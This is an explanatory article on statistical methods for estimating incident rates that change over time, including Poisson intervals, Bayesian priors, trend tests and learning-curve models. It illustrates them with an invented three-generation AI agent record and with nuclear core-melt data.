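# Estimating incident rates when safety practice improves, and pooling records across generations of systems

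## What does an incident rate measure, and when is it constant?

An incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of operation, such as accidents per reactor-year or crashes per million miles. Engineers and regulators use these rates to compare systems, set safety targets and forecast how many accidents a growing fleet will have. In nuclear power, analysts also use them in probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates an accident's probability from the chains of failures that could cause it. *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003) gave analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and elsewhere methods for estimating these rates, both for a single plant and for plants in general.

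The calculation is a simple division. But serious incidents are rare, so a short record contains few of them and leaves the rate very uncertain. A longer record would help if the system stayed the same, but often it changes as operators learn from mistakes, regulators tighten rules, and manufacturers replace old models. The analyst then has a little evidence about the present system and a lot about systems that no longer exist. The methods for dealing with this all start from the simple case in which nothing changes.

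### Incidents and exposure

An incident is an event that meets a stated definition of harm or near-harm, and changing the definition can change the count considerably. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of failures and security disclosures involving AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools or on delegated authority. The agent itself acted in 380 of these records. In the rest, for instance, the agent was the target of an attack, or a person acted on its output. Of the 380, 336 involve generative systems, so a count limited to those would exclude almost a third of the catalogue.

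Nuclear power has the same problem. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) compares two public lists of nuclear events. The list from the newspaper The Guardian has 24 events and the one from the researcher Benjamin Sovacool has 99, partly because Sovacool used a US definition that counts any accident that kills someone or causes more than $50,000 of property damage. Both lists contain the same core melts (accidents in which the reactor's fuel melts), so they differ mostly in the less severe events.

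The incident rate also depends on whether one counts causes or consequences. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, and Rose and Sweeting count them as one accident because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three. Counting once per cause is the better default, for the mathematical reason given below.

Exposure is the amount of operation in which incidents could have happened. Without it a count means very little. Take an invented fleet of delivery vans:

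- Year 1: 10 incidents in 1 million miles, or 10 per million miles.
- Year 2: 20 incidents in 4 million miles, or 5 per million miles.

The vans drove four times as many miles at half the incident rate per mile, so the number of incidents doubled. Someone who saw only the number of incidents would wrongly conclude that the vans had become more dangerous.

Whether an incident rate has risen or fallen can also depend on the unit of exposure. If a new AI agent completes three times as many tasks per hour as the old one and has twice as many incidents per hour, its rate per hour has doubled but its rate per task has fallen by a third. The rate per hour is the relevant one for deciding whether to run the agent overnight, but if the amount of work is fixed, the rate per task is more relevant.

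For AI systems, the exposure is often missing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of how reliability methods carry over to AI, lists rarely reported exposure among the field's problems. When a collection has incident narratives but no denominators, the review advises using the narratives to sort causes and not reporting rates.

### The Poisson process

The standard model for rare incidents is the Poisson process. It assumes that incidents occur one at a time, at a constant rate, and independently, so that one incident does not make another more or less likely.

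Write λ for the rate and E for the exposure. Cut the exposure into n slices so thin that no slice has room for two incidents. Each slice then contains an incident with probability λE/n, and the chance that every slice stays empty is (1 − λE/n)ⁿ. As the slices get thinner, this chance approaches e^(−λE). The same limit for exactly k occupied slices gives the Poisson formula:

P(k incidents) = e^(−λE) × (λE)^k / k!

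Suppose the rate is 2 per million hours and the system runs for 1 million hours a year, so that λE = 2 for each year. The formula gives a 14% chance of no incidents in a year, 27% of one, 27% of two, 18% of three and 14% of four or more. A system whose safety has not changed can therefore have no incidents one year and four the next. In a Poisson process the variance of the count equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, which is about 10 when the analyst expects 100 incidents and about 1.4 when she expects two.

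In practice she knows the count, y, and wants the rate. The natural estimate is y/E, the value of λ that makes the observed count most probable. For a range around it, analysts use limits like those tabulated in *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution* (Garwood, 1936). The lower 95% limit is the expected count at which y or more incidents would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the expected count at which y or fewer would. Dividing both by E turns them into rates.

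These limits can be calculated directly from the chi-square distribution. For y incidents, the lower limit is half the 2.5% point with 2y degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5% point with 2y + 2. The teaching notes *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* list the limits for every count up to 30. For two incidents, they are 0.24 and 7.22.

Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the Poisson distribution itself rather than an approximation. Counts are whole numbers, so no rule can give exactly 95% coverage at every rate, and this one makes the interval wider than necessary. *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* shows that when the true expected count is below 3.69, the upper limit can never fall below it, because even a count of zero has an upper limit of 3.69.

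Rose and Sweeting apply the method to core melts. They count four in power reactors over 14,766 reactor-years through 2011, or about one in 3,700 reactor-years. The exact limits for a count of four are 1.09 and 10.24, so even with worldwide data the interval spans a factor of nine, from one in 13,548 to one in 1,442 reactor-years.

Counting Fukushima as three melts would bring the total to six, and the same formulas would give one in 2,461, with an interval from one in about 6,700 to one in about 1,130. Six reactors did melt, so the estimate is fine as a tally of ruined reactors. But the interval would be too narrow relative to the estimate, because the formula would treat three consequences of one tsunami as three independent pieces of evidence.

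### When nothing has happened yet

With no incidents on record the estimate y/E is zero, which hardly anyone believes. An upper bound is still available, and it is easy to derive. The chance of no incidents in exposure E is e^(−λE). Set this equal to 0.05 and solve: λE = ln 20 = 2.996. Any rate above about 3/E would have produced at least one incident with a probability above 95%, so 3/E is the 95% upper bound on the rate. (The 3.69 mentioned earlier is larger because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% in each tail.)

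Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. If none of n patients had the complication, and n is above 30, the risk could still be as high as 3/n. The rule also gives the incident-free operating time needed to support a bound. A system must run for 1.5 million hours without an incident to support a bound of 2 incidents per million hours, and for 15 million hours to support a bound ten times lower.

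A bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the new one had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old risk, though nothing about the new agent suggests that it is worse. If it were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The clean record is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and it is sensible to rely on what was already known about contrast agents.

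### Adding what is already known

Bayesian updating does this leaning formally. The analyst expresses her initial view of the rate as a probability distribution, the prior, and multiplies it by the probability of the data at each possible rate. For Poisson counts the convenient prior is the Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). The probability of y incidents in exposure E is proportional to λ^y e^(−λE). Their product is proportional to

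λ^(a+y−1) e^(−(b+E)λ),

which is a Gamma distribution again, with a + y in place of a and b + E in place of b. So a prior worth a events in exposure b becomes, after the data, a distribution worth a + y events in exposure b + E. The new average is (a + y)/(b + E). It lies between the prior rate a/b and the observed rate y/E, nearer to whichever has more exposure behind it.

Suppose the prior is equivalent to observing 2 incidents in half a million hours, or 4 per million, and the system then has 2 incidents in 1 million hours. The updated distribution is equivalent to 4 incidents in 1.5 million hours, with a mean of 2.7 per million and a central 95% range of 0.7 to 5.8. The data alone would have given a range of 0.24 to 7.2. The narrowing comes entirely from the prior, so the narrower range is only as reliable as the prior.

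The prior hardly matters when there are many incidents, but it matters a great deal when there are none, even if the analyst tries to choose one that contains no information. Three conventional priors for a Poisson rate set b to zero and a to 1, one half, or a number close to zero. After an incident-free exposure E, they give 95% upper limits of 3.0/E, 1.9/E and practically zero, respectively. Winkler and colleagues found the same problem with their patients, for whom equally respectable "noninformative" priors gave upper limits from near zero to 1.8%. They conclude that analysts should stop looking for a neutral prior and state what they believe.

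Their own example shows that choosing a prior takes care too. They suppose a doctor who expects the new agent to carry the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and is 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. The prior that fits these beliefs is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 clean cases, the expected risk falls sevenfold to 0.022%, even though the old risk would more likely than not have produced the same clean record. The fall is this large because a prior with a as small as 0.042 puts most of the probability on risks very close to zero and a little on large ones, and the clean record removes the large ones. The doctor's two beliefs sound reasonable, but together they imply a prior whose shape few doctors would have chosen.

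Winkler and colleagues also warn against using a cautious upper bound in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives a chance of just under 2% that she had the disorder, compared with about 5% using the average of their updated distribution. The bound was cautious about the test's accuracy, but it understated the chance that she was ill.

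### When counts scatter too much

Real counts often vary more than a Poisson process allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. One reason is clustering, where a single fault sets off several incidents. Suppose every fault produced two log entries. Twelve entries would then represent six independent causes, and the variance of the entry count would be twice its mean. Over 2 million hours, an analyst who treated the twelve entries as independent would report an interval of 3.1 to 10.5 per million hours. The correct interval is wider, 2.2 to 13.1, which is why it helps to count once per cause.

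Overdispersion also appears when the rate differs between places, users or weeks. If the expected count varies between periods with mean μ and variance τ², the observed counts have variance μ + τ², as *A statistical simulation model for field testing of non-target organisms* sets out. In the classic example, 647 women worked with six-inch shells, and 447 had no accident while 26 had three or more. A Poisson distribution with the same average predicts about 406 and 8. Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, explained the difference by assuming that each woman's accidents followed a Poisson distribution with her own average.

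If those averages follow a Gamma distribution, the counts follow the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + μ²/k. When k is very large, this is close to the Poisson distribution, and when k is small, the counts vary much more. With μ = 12 and k = 4 the variance is 48, against 12 for the Poisson, so the standard deviation doubles from about 3.5 to about 7. The Gamma distribution here describes real differences among many rates, whereas in Bayesian updating it described uncertainty about one fixed rate. Estimating k requires counts from several periods or sites, because a single total, however large, doesn't show how much the counts vary. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* lists overdispersion and dependence among the persistent difficulties of AI field records, so an interval that assumes neither is present is probably too narrow for those records.

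A rate that changes over time can look much like overdispersion. Yearly counts of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 over equal exposures have a mean of 5 and a variance of 10, which is twice the variance expected from a Poisson process with that mean. Reordering the counts as 5, 1, 9, 3 and 7 leaves the mean and variance unchanged but removes the steady fall, which is the only sign that something is getting safer.

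A constant rate is thus an approximation that holds while the equipment, users, safeguards and reporting habits stay roughly the same. Reporting habits matter because if staff start to file incidents they used to ignore, the measured rate rises even though safety has not changed. If the rate drifts but incidents remain independent, the total count still follows a Poisson distribution, and y/E is still a sound estimate of the average rate over the record, though it may be a bad estimate of the current rate.

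### Three generations of an invented system

The following records are invented and cover three successive generations of an AI agent. A generation is a version that differs enough from the previous one that its incident rate may also differ. Exposure is measured in agent-hours, the total hours that copies of the agent run.

| Generation | Incidents | Exposure (million agent-hours) | Rate per million | Exact 95% interval |
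|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 3.1 to 10.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1.4 to 5.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |

The fall in the estimates from 6 to 3 to 2 may not reflect progress, because the interval for generation 3 covers a thirtyfold range and includes the estimates for both earlier generations. If generation 3's true rate were 6 incidents per million hours, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer in a million hours. With more exposure, the interval would be narrower. For example, 20 incidents in 10 million hours would give an interval of 1.2 to 3.1, but generation 4 may well have replaced generation 3 by then.

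So the analyst looks at the older records, which hold 21 of the 23 incidents. Adding all the records together gives 23 incidents in 6 million hours, or 3.8 per million hours, with an interval of 2.4 to 5.8. This interval is much narrower, but it is for the average rate of three systems. If the rate has fallen, the pooled estimate will make generation 3 look worse than it is. To do better, she has to decide how to model the change in the rate over time or between generations, and how much an hour of generation 1's operation, with or without an incident, should count as evidence about generation 3.

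## How is a rate that changes over time modelled?

To let the rate change, the analyst replaces the constant λ in the Poisson process with a function λ(t), the rate at time t. Incidents still occur one at a time and independently of each other. Statisticians call this a non-homogeneous, or time-varying, Poisson process.

The expected number of incidents by time t is the area under the rate curve:

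Λ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du

The number of incidents between any two moments follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the area under the rate curve between them. If the rate falls in a straight line from 1 a month to zero over ten months, the area under the line is 5. The expected number of incidents is therefore five, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−5), or about 0.7%.

To fit a curve she needs the probability of the record under each candidate. Suppose she watches from time 0 to time T and sees incidents at t₁, …, tₙ. The thin slices used for the constant rate work here too. A slice of width h with an incident at tᵢ contributes λ(tᵢ)h, and the empty slices together contribute e^(−Λ(T)). The factors of h are the same for every curve, so she can drop them, which leaves the likelihood:

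L = λ(t₁) × … × λ(tₙ) × e^(−Λ(T))

Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, derives a more general version, in which the rate may also depend on past events. A rate curve has a high likelihood if it is high when incidents occurred and low the rest of the time. With a constant rate λ and n incidents in time T, the likelihood is λⁿe^(−λT), which is largest when λ is n/T, the simple division used earlier.

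In the Poisson version, the rate depends only on time, so an incident does not change it. Engineers call this minimal repair, meaning that a repair returns the system to its condition just before the failure. This is an odd assumption for safety work, where an accident often leads to an investigation and a fix. It causes little error if improvement comes from many small changes that would have happened anyway. But if each accident causes a sharp drop in the rate, the analyst needs a model in which the rate depends on past incidents.

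### Testing for a trend

In an invented example, a system has incidents at months 1, 2, 4, 7 and 13 of a 24-month record. Three incidents came in the first four months and two in the next twenty, so the system seems to have become safer. The Laplace test checks whether a constant rate could easily produce such a pattern by chance.

If the rate is constant, then five incidents in 24 months behave like five dates drawn at random from those months. Their average should be near month 12. A random date between 0 and T has mean T/2 and variance T²/12, so the sum of n such dates has mean nT/2 and standard deviation T√(n/12). The test statistic is the distance of the actual sum from its mean, in standard deviations:

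U = (Σtᵢ − nT/2) / (T√(n/12))

Here the sum is 27, its expected value is 60 and its standard deviation is 15.5, so U is −33/15.5, or −2.13. If the rate were constant, U would be at least this far from zero about 3.3% of the time by the normal approximation, and 3.0% by exact calculation.

The Military Handbook test uses the logarithms of the times instead of the times. Its statistic, 2Σ ln(T/tᵢ), is 18.6 here, and a constant rate would give a value this extreme in either direction about 9% of the time. The evidence therefore meets the conventional 5% limit under the Laplace test but not under this one. As Lindqvist explains, the Laplace test is best for detecting a rate that changes by a fixed percentage per month, and the Military Handbook test is best for a rate that follows a power of time. With five incidents, the choice of test can change the conclusion, so the analyst should make it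 before she sees the data.

A small p-value also doesn't prove that safety improved, because both tests compare the record with a constant-rate Poisson process, and a record can differ from that in other ways. For example, if a logging system entered each of the five incidents twice, the statistic would move from −2.13 to −3.01 without any new evidence. Lindqvist cites simulations in which both tests gave badly misleading results because the gaps between failures did not vary as they would in a Poisson process. One remedy, from Lewis and Robinson, is to divide the Laplace statistic by the coefficient of variation of the gaps (their standard deviation divided by their mean).

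Ignoring differences between systems can also mislead. In his 1963 data on the air conditioning of 17 Boeing 720 aircraft, Frank Proschan found no significant trend within individual planes. But when he pooled the gaps between failures from all the planes, a unit seemed less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure (p = 0.007), because the long gaps came mostly from the more reliable units. When Lindqvist refitted the data and allowed for differences between planes, he found a slight trend towards more frequent failures (p = 0.022).

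Something similar can happen in a fleet's incident record. If half the units have 10 incidents per million hours and the other half have 2, the average is 6. If the operator retires the worse half, the average falls to 2, though no remaining unit is safer than before. The fall is real for the purpose of forecasting the fleet's accidents, but the operator can't keep lowering the rate this way indefinitely.

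### The shape of the improvement

A trend test does not estimate today's rate or forecast future rates. The analyst needs to fit a specific curve to do either, and each common curve makes its own assumption about how systems get safer.

**Log-linear trend.** The rate changes by the same percentage in every month:

λ(t) = e^(α + βt)

When β is negative, the rate falls by the same percentage every month. For the five incidents, the best-fitting rate starts at 0.88 incidents a month and falls by 16% each month, reaching 0.014 at month 24.

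**Power-law process.** The expected cumulative count is a power of elapsed time:

Λ(t) = atᵇ, so that λ(t) = abtᵇ⁻¹

The system is improving if b is below 1. Each doubling of elapsed time multiplies the rate by 2ᵇ⁻¹, so early gains come quickly and later ones take longer. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, plotted cumulative failure rates of equipment under development against operating time on logarithmic scales and found that they fell roughly along a straight line. Crow (1974), in *Reliability Analysis for Complex, Repairable Systems*, modelled this pattern as a Poisson process. According to *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a manual from the reliability software maker ReliaSoft, Duane's model is deterministic, while Crow's is probabilistic and so can be used to test whether reliability has grown. AMSAA is the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity. The model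 is also called Weibull intensity or the power law process, as JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026) notes.

The estimate needs only a calculator:

b = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

The five logarithms are 3.18, 2.48, 1.79, 1.23 and 0.61, which add up to 9.30. So b is 5/9.30, or 0.54, and the rate falls by 27% with each doubling of time. The current rate is bn/T, which is 0.54 × 5/24, or about 0.11 a month. The usual calculation averages over the whole record and gives 0.21 a month, nearly double the current rate.

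An exponent estimated from five incidents is very uncertain. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 1.10, so the data are also consistent with a slightly rising rate. According to ReliaSoft's *Unbiasing Beta for the Crow-AMSAA (NHPP) Model*, the usual method gives too high an exponent on average, especially with small samples, and so tends to understate the improvement. For a record that stops at a fixed time, multiplying the exponent by (n − 1)/n corrects this bias, which lowers the exponent to 0.43 and the current rate to 0.09.

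The estimated exponent can remain imprecise even with more incidents. NIST's *NHPP power law*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, lists 13 failure times simulated from a power-law process with an exponent of exactly 0.4. For that record, the formula gives an exponent of 0.45, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.67. This is the best case, because the data are known to follow the model.

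The power law also depends on where time starts. A log-linear fit gives the same monthly percentage change whether the analyst numbers the months from the system's launch or from 1900. To fit a power law, the analyst must know when improvement began, and counting from the start of a record that begins halfway through a system's life gives a different curve.

**A finite stock of faults.** Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, modelled software that starts with a limited number of faults. Suppose the expected number is a, each fault surfaces independently at rate k, and programmers remove it at once without adding new ones. By time t a fault has surfaced with probability 1 − e^(−kt), so

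Λ(t) = a(1 − e^(−kt)) and λ(t) = ake^(−kt)

This rate falls by a fixed percentage per month, so it is a falling log-linear trend with a different explanation. The best fit to the five incidents is a stock of 5.08 faults, of which 5 have surfaced. The conclusion that almost no faults remain depends entirely on the assumption that each fix works and adds no new faults. If the average incident date is later than the midpoint of the record, the best-fitting stock is infinite.

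In a **change-point** model, the rate is constant until some moment and then jumps to a new level, for instance because a regulator has changed the rules. Curves can also have breaks. The manual for *nhpp*, a function in the statistical language R, describes a power law in segments, with breaks set by the user or the program.

Choosing the break point from the data is risky. For the five incidents, the best-fitting break comes just after month 13, with a rate of 0.38 a month before it and zero afterwards. At the earlier rate, the chance of eleven months without an incident is 1.5%. But the program put the break there because the incidents stopped there, so the 1.5% overstates the evidence for a change. If the analyst had known beforehand that new rules took effect at month 12, she would compare four incidents in the first year with one in the second. If the rate were constant, at least four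 of the five would fall in the first year 19% of the time.

**Isotonic regression** finds the best-fitting curve while assuming only that the rate never rises. When a period has a higher rate than the one before it, the method merges the two and uses their combined rate. For example, if three versions of a product have 12, 9 and 4 incidents in 2, 3 and 1 million hours, their rates are 6, 3 and 4 per million hours. The third rate is higher than the second, so the method merges those two versions into 13 incidents in 4 million hours. The fitted rates are then 6, 3.25 and 3.25.

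The assumption is modest, but the fit can be poor at the end of a record. For the five incidents, the fitted rate since month 13 is zero, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.27 a month for those eleven months. The fit also provides no forecast beyond the analyst's initial assumption that the rate won't rise.

A **state-space model** assumes that the rate drifts up or down by a random amount each period, and the analyst updates the estimate as new counts come in. A convenient version reuses the Gamma distribution from Bayesian updating, where a represents past incidents and b represents past exposure. Before each new period, the analyst multiplies both by the same number below 1. This leaves the estimated rate, a/b, unchanged but gives past evidence less weight, so the next count moves the estimate more.

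Suppose the 24 months are split into half-years with 3, 1, 1 and 0 incidents, there is no prior evidence, and the weight of old evidence is halved at each step. The weighted count is 3/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 0 = 1.125. The weighted exposure is 6 × (1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1) = 11.25 months, which gives a rate of 0.10 a month. The weighted exposure will never exceed 12 months, however long the record becomes. The model can therefore follow a rate that stalls or reverses, but the analyst loses most of the information in the old data and has to choose how quickly to discount it.

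The curves give very different results for the same five incidents:

| Form | Rate at month 24 (per month) | Expected incidents in the next 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.21 | 5.0 |
| Log-linear trend, or finite stock of faults | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| Power-law process | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| Change point chosen by the data | 0 | 0 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0 at most |
| State-space model, halving every six months | 0.10 | 2.4 |

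The log-linear curve puts today's rate at 0.014, an eighth of the power-law estimate. The record is about four times as probable under the log-linear curve as under the power law, which is only weak evidence for the log-linear curve. An approximate 95% interval for the log-linear estimate runs from 0.0004 to 0.43, which includes the power-law estimate. An analyst who reported only the best-fitting curve would leave out most of the uncertainty about today's rate.

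### The choice of clock

So far t has meant months, but it can be any quantity that never decreases. Lindqvist lists operating time, number of cycles, kilometres driven and the length of a crack. Safety analysts mostly choose between calendar time, cumulative exposure and the generation number.

The choice of clock can create or remove a trend. Suppose the operator of the invented system ran three copies in the first year and one in the second. The total exposure is then 48 copy-months, and the five incidents came after 3, 6, 12, 21 and 37 copy-months. On this clock the Laplace statistic is −1.32, and a constant rate would produce a value at least this far from zero 19% of the time. Much of the apparent improvement came from running fewer copies. In a growing fleet, like that of the delivery vans, calendar time makes the trend look worse than it is.

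Even when every rate is measured per unit of exposure, the analyst has to decide what drives the improvement. Calendar time is a natural choice if the improvement comes from outside the system, through new regulations or better materials. Cumulative exposure suits improvement that comes from staff learning as they operate the system. If safety changes mainly when the manufacturer releases a new version, the generation number fits best.

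Calendar time and cumulative exposure often rise together in the record, so the data can't show which one the rate follows, but the choice affects the forecast. For example, if the rate follows a power law in cumulative exposure with b = 0.54, it falls by 27% each time exposure doubles. While total exposure doubles every year, the rate also falls by 27% a year, exactly as it would under a log-linear trend in calendar time. Once the fleet stops growing, each doubling takes longer than the last and the rate falls more slowly. An analyst who had fitted the log-linear trend would still forecast a fall of 27% a year.

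Suppose the rate has fallen by 46% per generation, with one release a year, and the manufacturer then starts releasing every six months. The rate will fall by 71% over the next year if the decline follows generations, but by 46%, as before, if it follows calendar time. The old counts can't show whether the manufacturer's faster schedule speeds up safety work or just divides the same work into smaller releases.

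The shape of a rate curve depends on the clock used to measure time. Measuring time by Λ(t), the expected count so far, turns any Poisson process with a time-varying rate into one with a constant rate of 1. An assumption such as "the trend will continue" therefore has no definite meaning until the analyst specifies the clock.

### A trend through the three generations

The three generations of the invented AI agent had 12, 9 and 2 incidents in 2, 3 and 1 million agent-hours. With only three totals, the natural choice is a log-linear trend across generations, in which each new generation multiplies the rate by the same factor, r. If generation 1's rate is A incidents per million agent-hours, the expected counts are 2A, 3Ar and Ar².

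The likelihood is largest when two fitted totals match the observed ones. The plain total must be 23. The total weighted by the number of steps since generation 1 must be 9 + 2 × 2, or 13:

A(2 + 3r + r²) = 23

A(3r + 2r²) = 13

Dividing one equation by the other removes A and leaves 33r² + 30r − 26 = 0. The positive solution is r = 0.543, which gives A = 5.86. So the rate falls by about 46% per generation.

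| Generation | Observed incidents | Fitted incidents | Fitted rate per million | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11.7 | 5.9 | 3.4 to 10.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 9.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 to 5.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 to 4.8 |
| 4 (forecast) | – | – | 0.94 | 0.18 to 4.8 |

Including the trend narrows generation 3's interval from a thirtyfold range to about an eightfold one, because the older records help to estimate its rate without pulling the estimate up to their average. But the interval for r runs from 0.28 to 1.04, so the rate may have fallen by almost three quarters with each generation or not fallen at all.

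That uncertainty about r makes the forecast for generation 4 so wide. On the logarithmic scale, the variance of a fitted rate has one part for the overall level and another for the slope:

variance = 1/23 + (g − 0.57)²/9.1

Here g is the number of steps since generation 1, 0.57 is its average over the 23 incidents, and 9.1 measures how widely the incidents spread across the generations. For generation 4, g is 3 and the variance is 0.043 + 0.651 = 0.694, with the slope accounting for 94% of it. The square root of the variance is 0.83, and e^(1.96 × 0.83) is 5.1, so the limits are 0.94 divided and multiplied by 5.1.

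The slope's contribution to the forecast's variance grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data. For a fifth generation, the forecast would be 0.51, with an interval of 0.05 to 4.9. With each further generation, the lower limit drops while the upper limit hardly moves, because the data are consistent with a flat trend. Forecasting further ahead therefore can't assure a manager that the rate is below, say, 3.

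These intervals assume Poisson variation. If the variance of the counts is twice that, perhaps because incidents cluster, the standard errors grow by a factor of √2 and the forecast interval for generation 4 becomes 0.09 to 9.4. Three totals are too few to check for this extra variation or to test the curve. With two free parameters in the fit, almost any smooth decline would seem to fit well.

A power law in cumulative exposure, for example, fits about as well, with an exponent of 0.59 and expected counts of 12.1, 8.6 and 2.3. But for the next million hours it forecasts a rate of 2.2 per million, more than twice the log-linear forecast. The power law measures learning by hours of exposure, and generation 3 ran for only a million hours, so it predicts little improvement between generations 3 and 4. The log-linear model counts each new generation as a full step. The log-linear forecast's interval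 of 0.18 to 4.8 includes 2.2, but only because r is so uncertain. With ten times as many incidents in every generation, the same two curves would still disagree about generation 4, and the interval would narrow to 0.56 to 1.6, which excludes 2.2.

### Will the improvement continue?

The forecast of 0.94 assumes that generation 4 improves on generation 3 as much as earlier generations improved on their predecessors. The records cover only past changes, and the likelihood does not require the next change to be similar.

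Improvement could stall. When NIST applies the power law, it assumes that the rate falls while engineers test a product and fix what they find, then stays at the last level reached when the test programme ends. On that assumption, generation 4 would have about 1.7 incidents per million hours. The rate could also go back up, because a new version often contains new code and functions, and people may use it for riskier work. In the finite-stock model, such a release brings a new stock of faults, whose size is hard to estimate from the number of old faults removed. A return to generation 2's level would mean 3.2 incidents per million hours.

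All of these rates lie within the forecast interval, but the interval assumes a steady improvement and covers only uncertainty about its size. If the trend might change, the true uncertainty is wider, and 4.8 is not an upper bound on generation 4's rate.

Generation 4's early record will help estimate its rate, but slowly. The chance of no incidents in the first million agent-hours is 39% if improvement continues, 18% if it stalls and 4% if the rate returns to generation 2's level. A million hours without an incident would roughly double the odds of continued improvement relative to a stall. It would take about 15 million agent-hours to distinguish a rate of 0.94 per million (continued improvement) from 1.7 (a stall) with the usual 5% error rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is two and a half times the total exposure of the three earlier generations.

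Failures can seem to show a reversal even while the underlying rate is still falling, as it was throughout NIST's simulated record. The ninth failure came at time 3,427 and the tenth at 11,871, after by far the longest gap in the record. Three more had occurred by time 15,053. An engineer watching this system would probably have celebrated during the gap, then looked for what had gone wrong when failures resumed.

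## Has the rate of nuclear accidents fallen?

On most of the lists that researchers have compiled, reactors have had fewer accidents per year of operation since the late 1980s than before. It is much less clear how far the rate has fallen and whether it is still falling. Four models of the same core melts put the rate just before Fukushima at anything from 0.1 to 6 per 10,000 reactor-years. (The world has had roughly 430 reactors since the late 1980s, and a fleet of that size takes 23 years to run for 10,000 reactor-years.)

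### Core melts since 1959

Vaurio (1984), in *Learning from Nuclear Accident Experience*, fitted several learning models to core-damage accidents in electricity-producing plants. In one model the rate depends on how many years reactors have operated, and in another on how many plants the industry has built. He also let the rate change at each accident, which drops the assumption of minimal repair. He estimated that the rate fell from 400 to 4 per 10,000 reactor-years during the industry's developmental phase. The probability that a plant had a serious flaw fell less, from 10% to 1%, and he attributed part of the fall in the accident rate to the growing number of plants.

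From 1985 to 2011 the world's reactors ran for roughly 11,500 reactor-years. At his final estimate of 4 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number in that time is 4.6. There were three: Chernobyl in 1986, Greifswald in East Germany in 1989 and Fukushima in 2011. A Poisson process with a mean of 4.6 gives three or fewer about a third of the time, so the later record fits his estimate but doesn't rule out further improvement.

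*How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) uses a list by Thomas Cochran that includes those three accidents. The list has ten full or partial core melts from 1959 to 2011, counting Fukushima once. Eight of the ten happened by the end of 1986, when operators had accumulated only about 4,000 of the nearly 15,000 reactor-years in the record. The rate was 20 per 10,000 reactor-years up to 1986 and 1.8 per 10,000 afterwards, with an exact 95% interval of 0.2 to 6.6 for the later rate. If the rate had been constant, the probability of at least eight of the ten happening that early would have been less than 0.1%. Splitting the record just after Chernobyl makes the later rate look lower, but the imbalance is too large for that to explain it.

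The evidence is weaker for commercial reactors alone. Rose and Sweeting leave out experimental reactors, and their sources do not list the partial melts at Greifswald and Saint-Laurent in France. Three of the four core melts they count happened by the end of 1986, a pattern that a constant rate would produce about 6% of the time.

### Four models of the same accidents

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque fitted four models to Cochran's list, first with data to 2010 and then with 2011 included, to see how much Fukushima changed each estimate. Rates in the table are per 10,000 reactor-years. The last column gives the chance of at least one core melt among 433 reactors in 2011, calculated from the 2010 rate.

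| Model | Rate in 2010 | Rate in 2011 | Increase | Chance of a core melt in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6.2 | 6.7 | 8% | 23% |
| Constant rate with a Gamma prior | 4.1 | 4.4 | 8% | 16% |
| Log-linear trend | 0.097 | 0.32 | 230% | 0.4% |
| State-space model | 0.44 | 19.5 | about 4,300% | 1.9% |

In the constant-rate model, every reactor since the 1950s is equally safe, so Fukushima, the tenth accident in a long record, barely changes the average. Hofert and Wüthrich also assumed a constant rate in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents* (2011), which was the first study of this kind according to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque. Their estimate changed considerably with the period they chose, as one would expect if the rate was not constant.

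The Gamma prior has the same weight as an observation of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years. It comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 probabilistic risk assessment of five US plants. Using the prior lowers the estimate by a third, but the model still has a constant accident rate, so Fukushima has the same small effect. This approach may also count some evidence twice, because the assessment drew on lessons from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which is also on Cochran's list.

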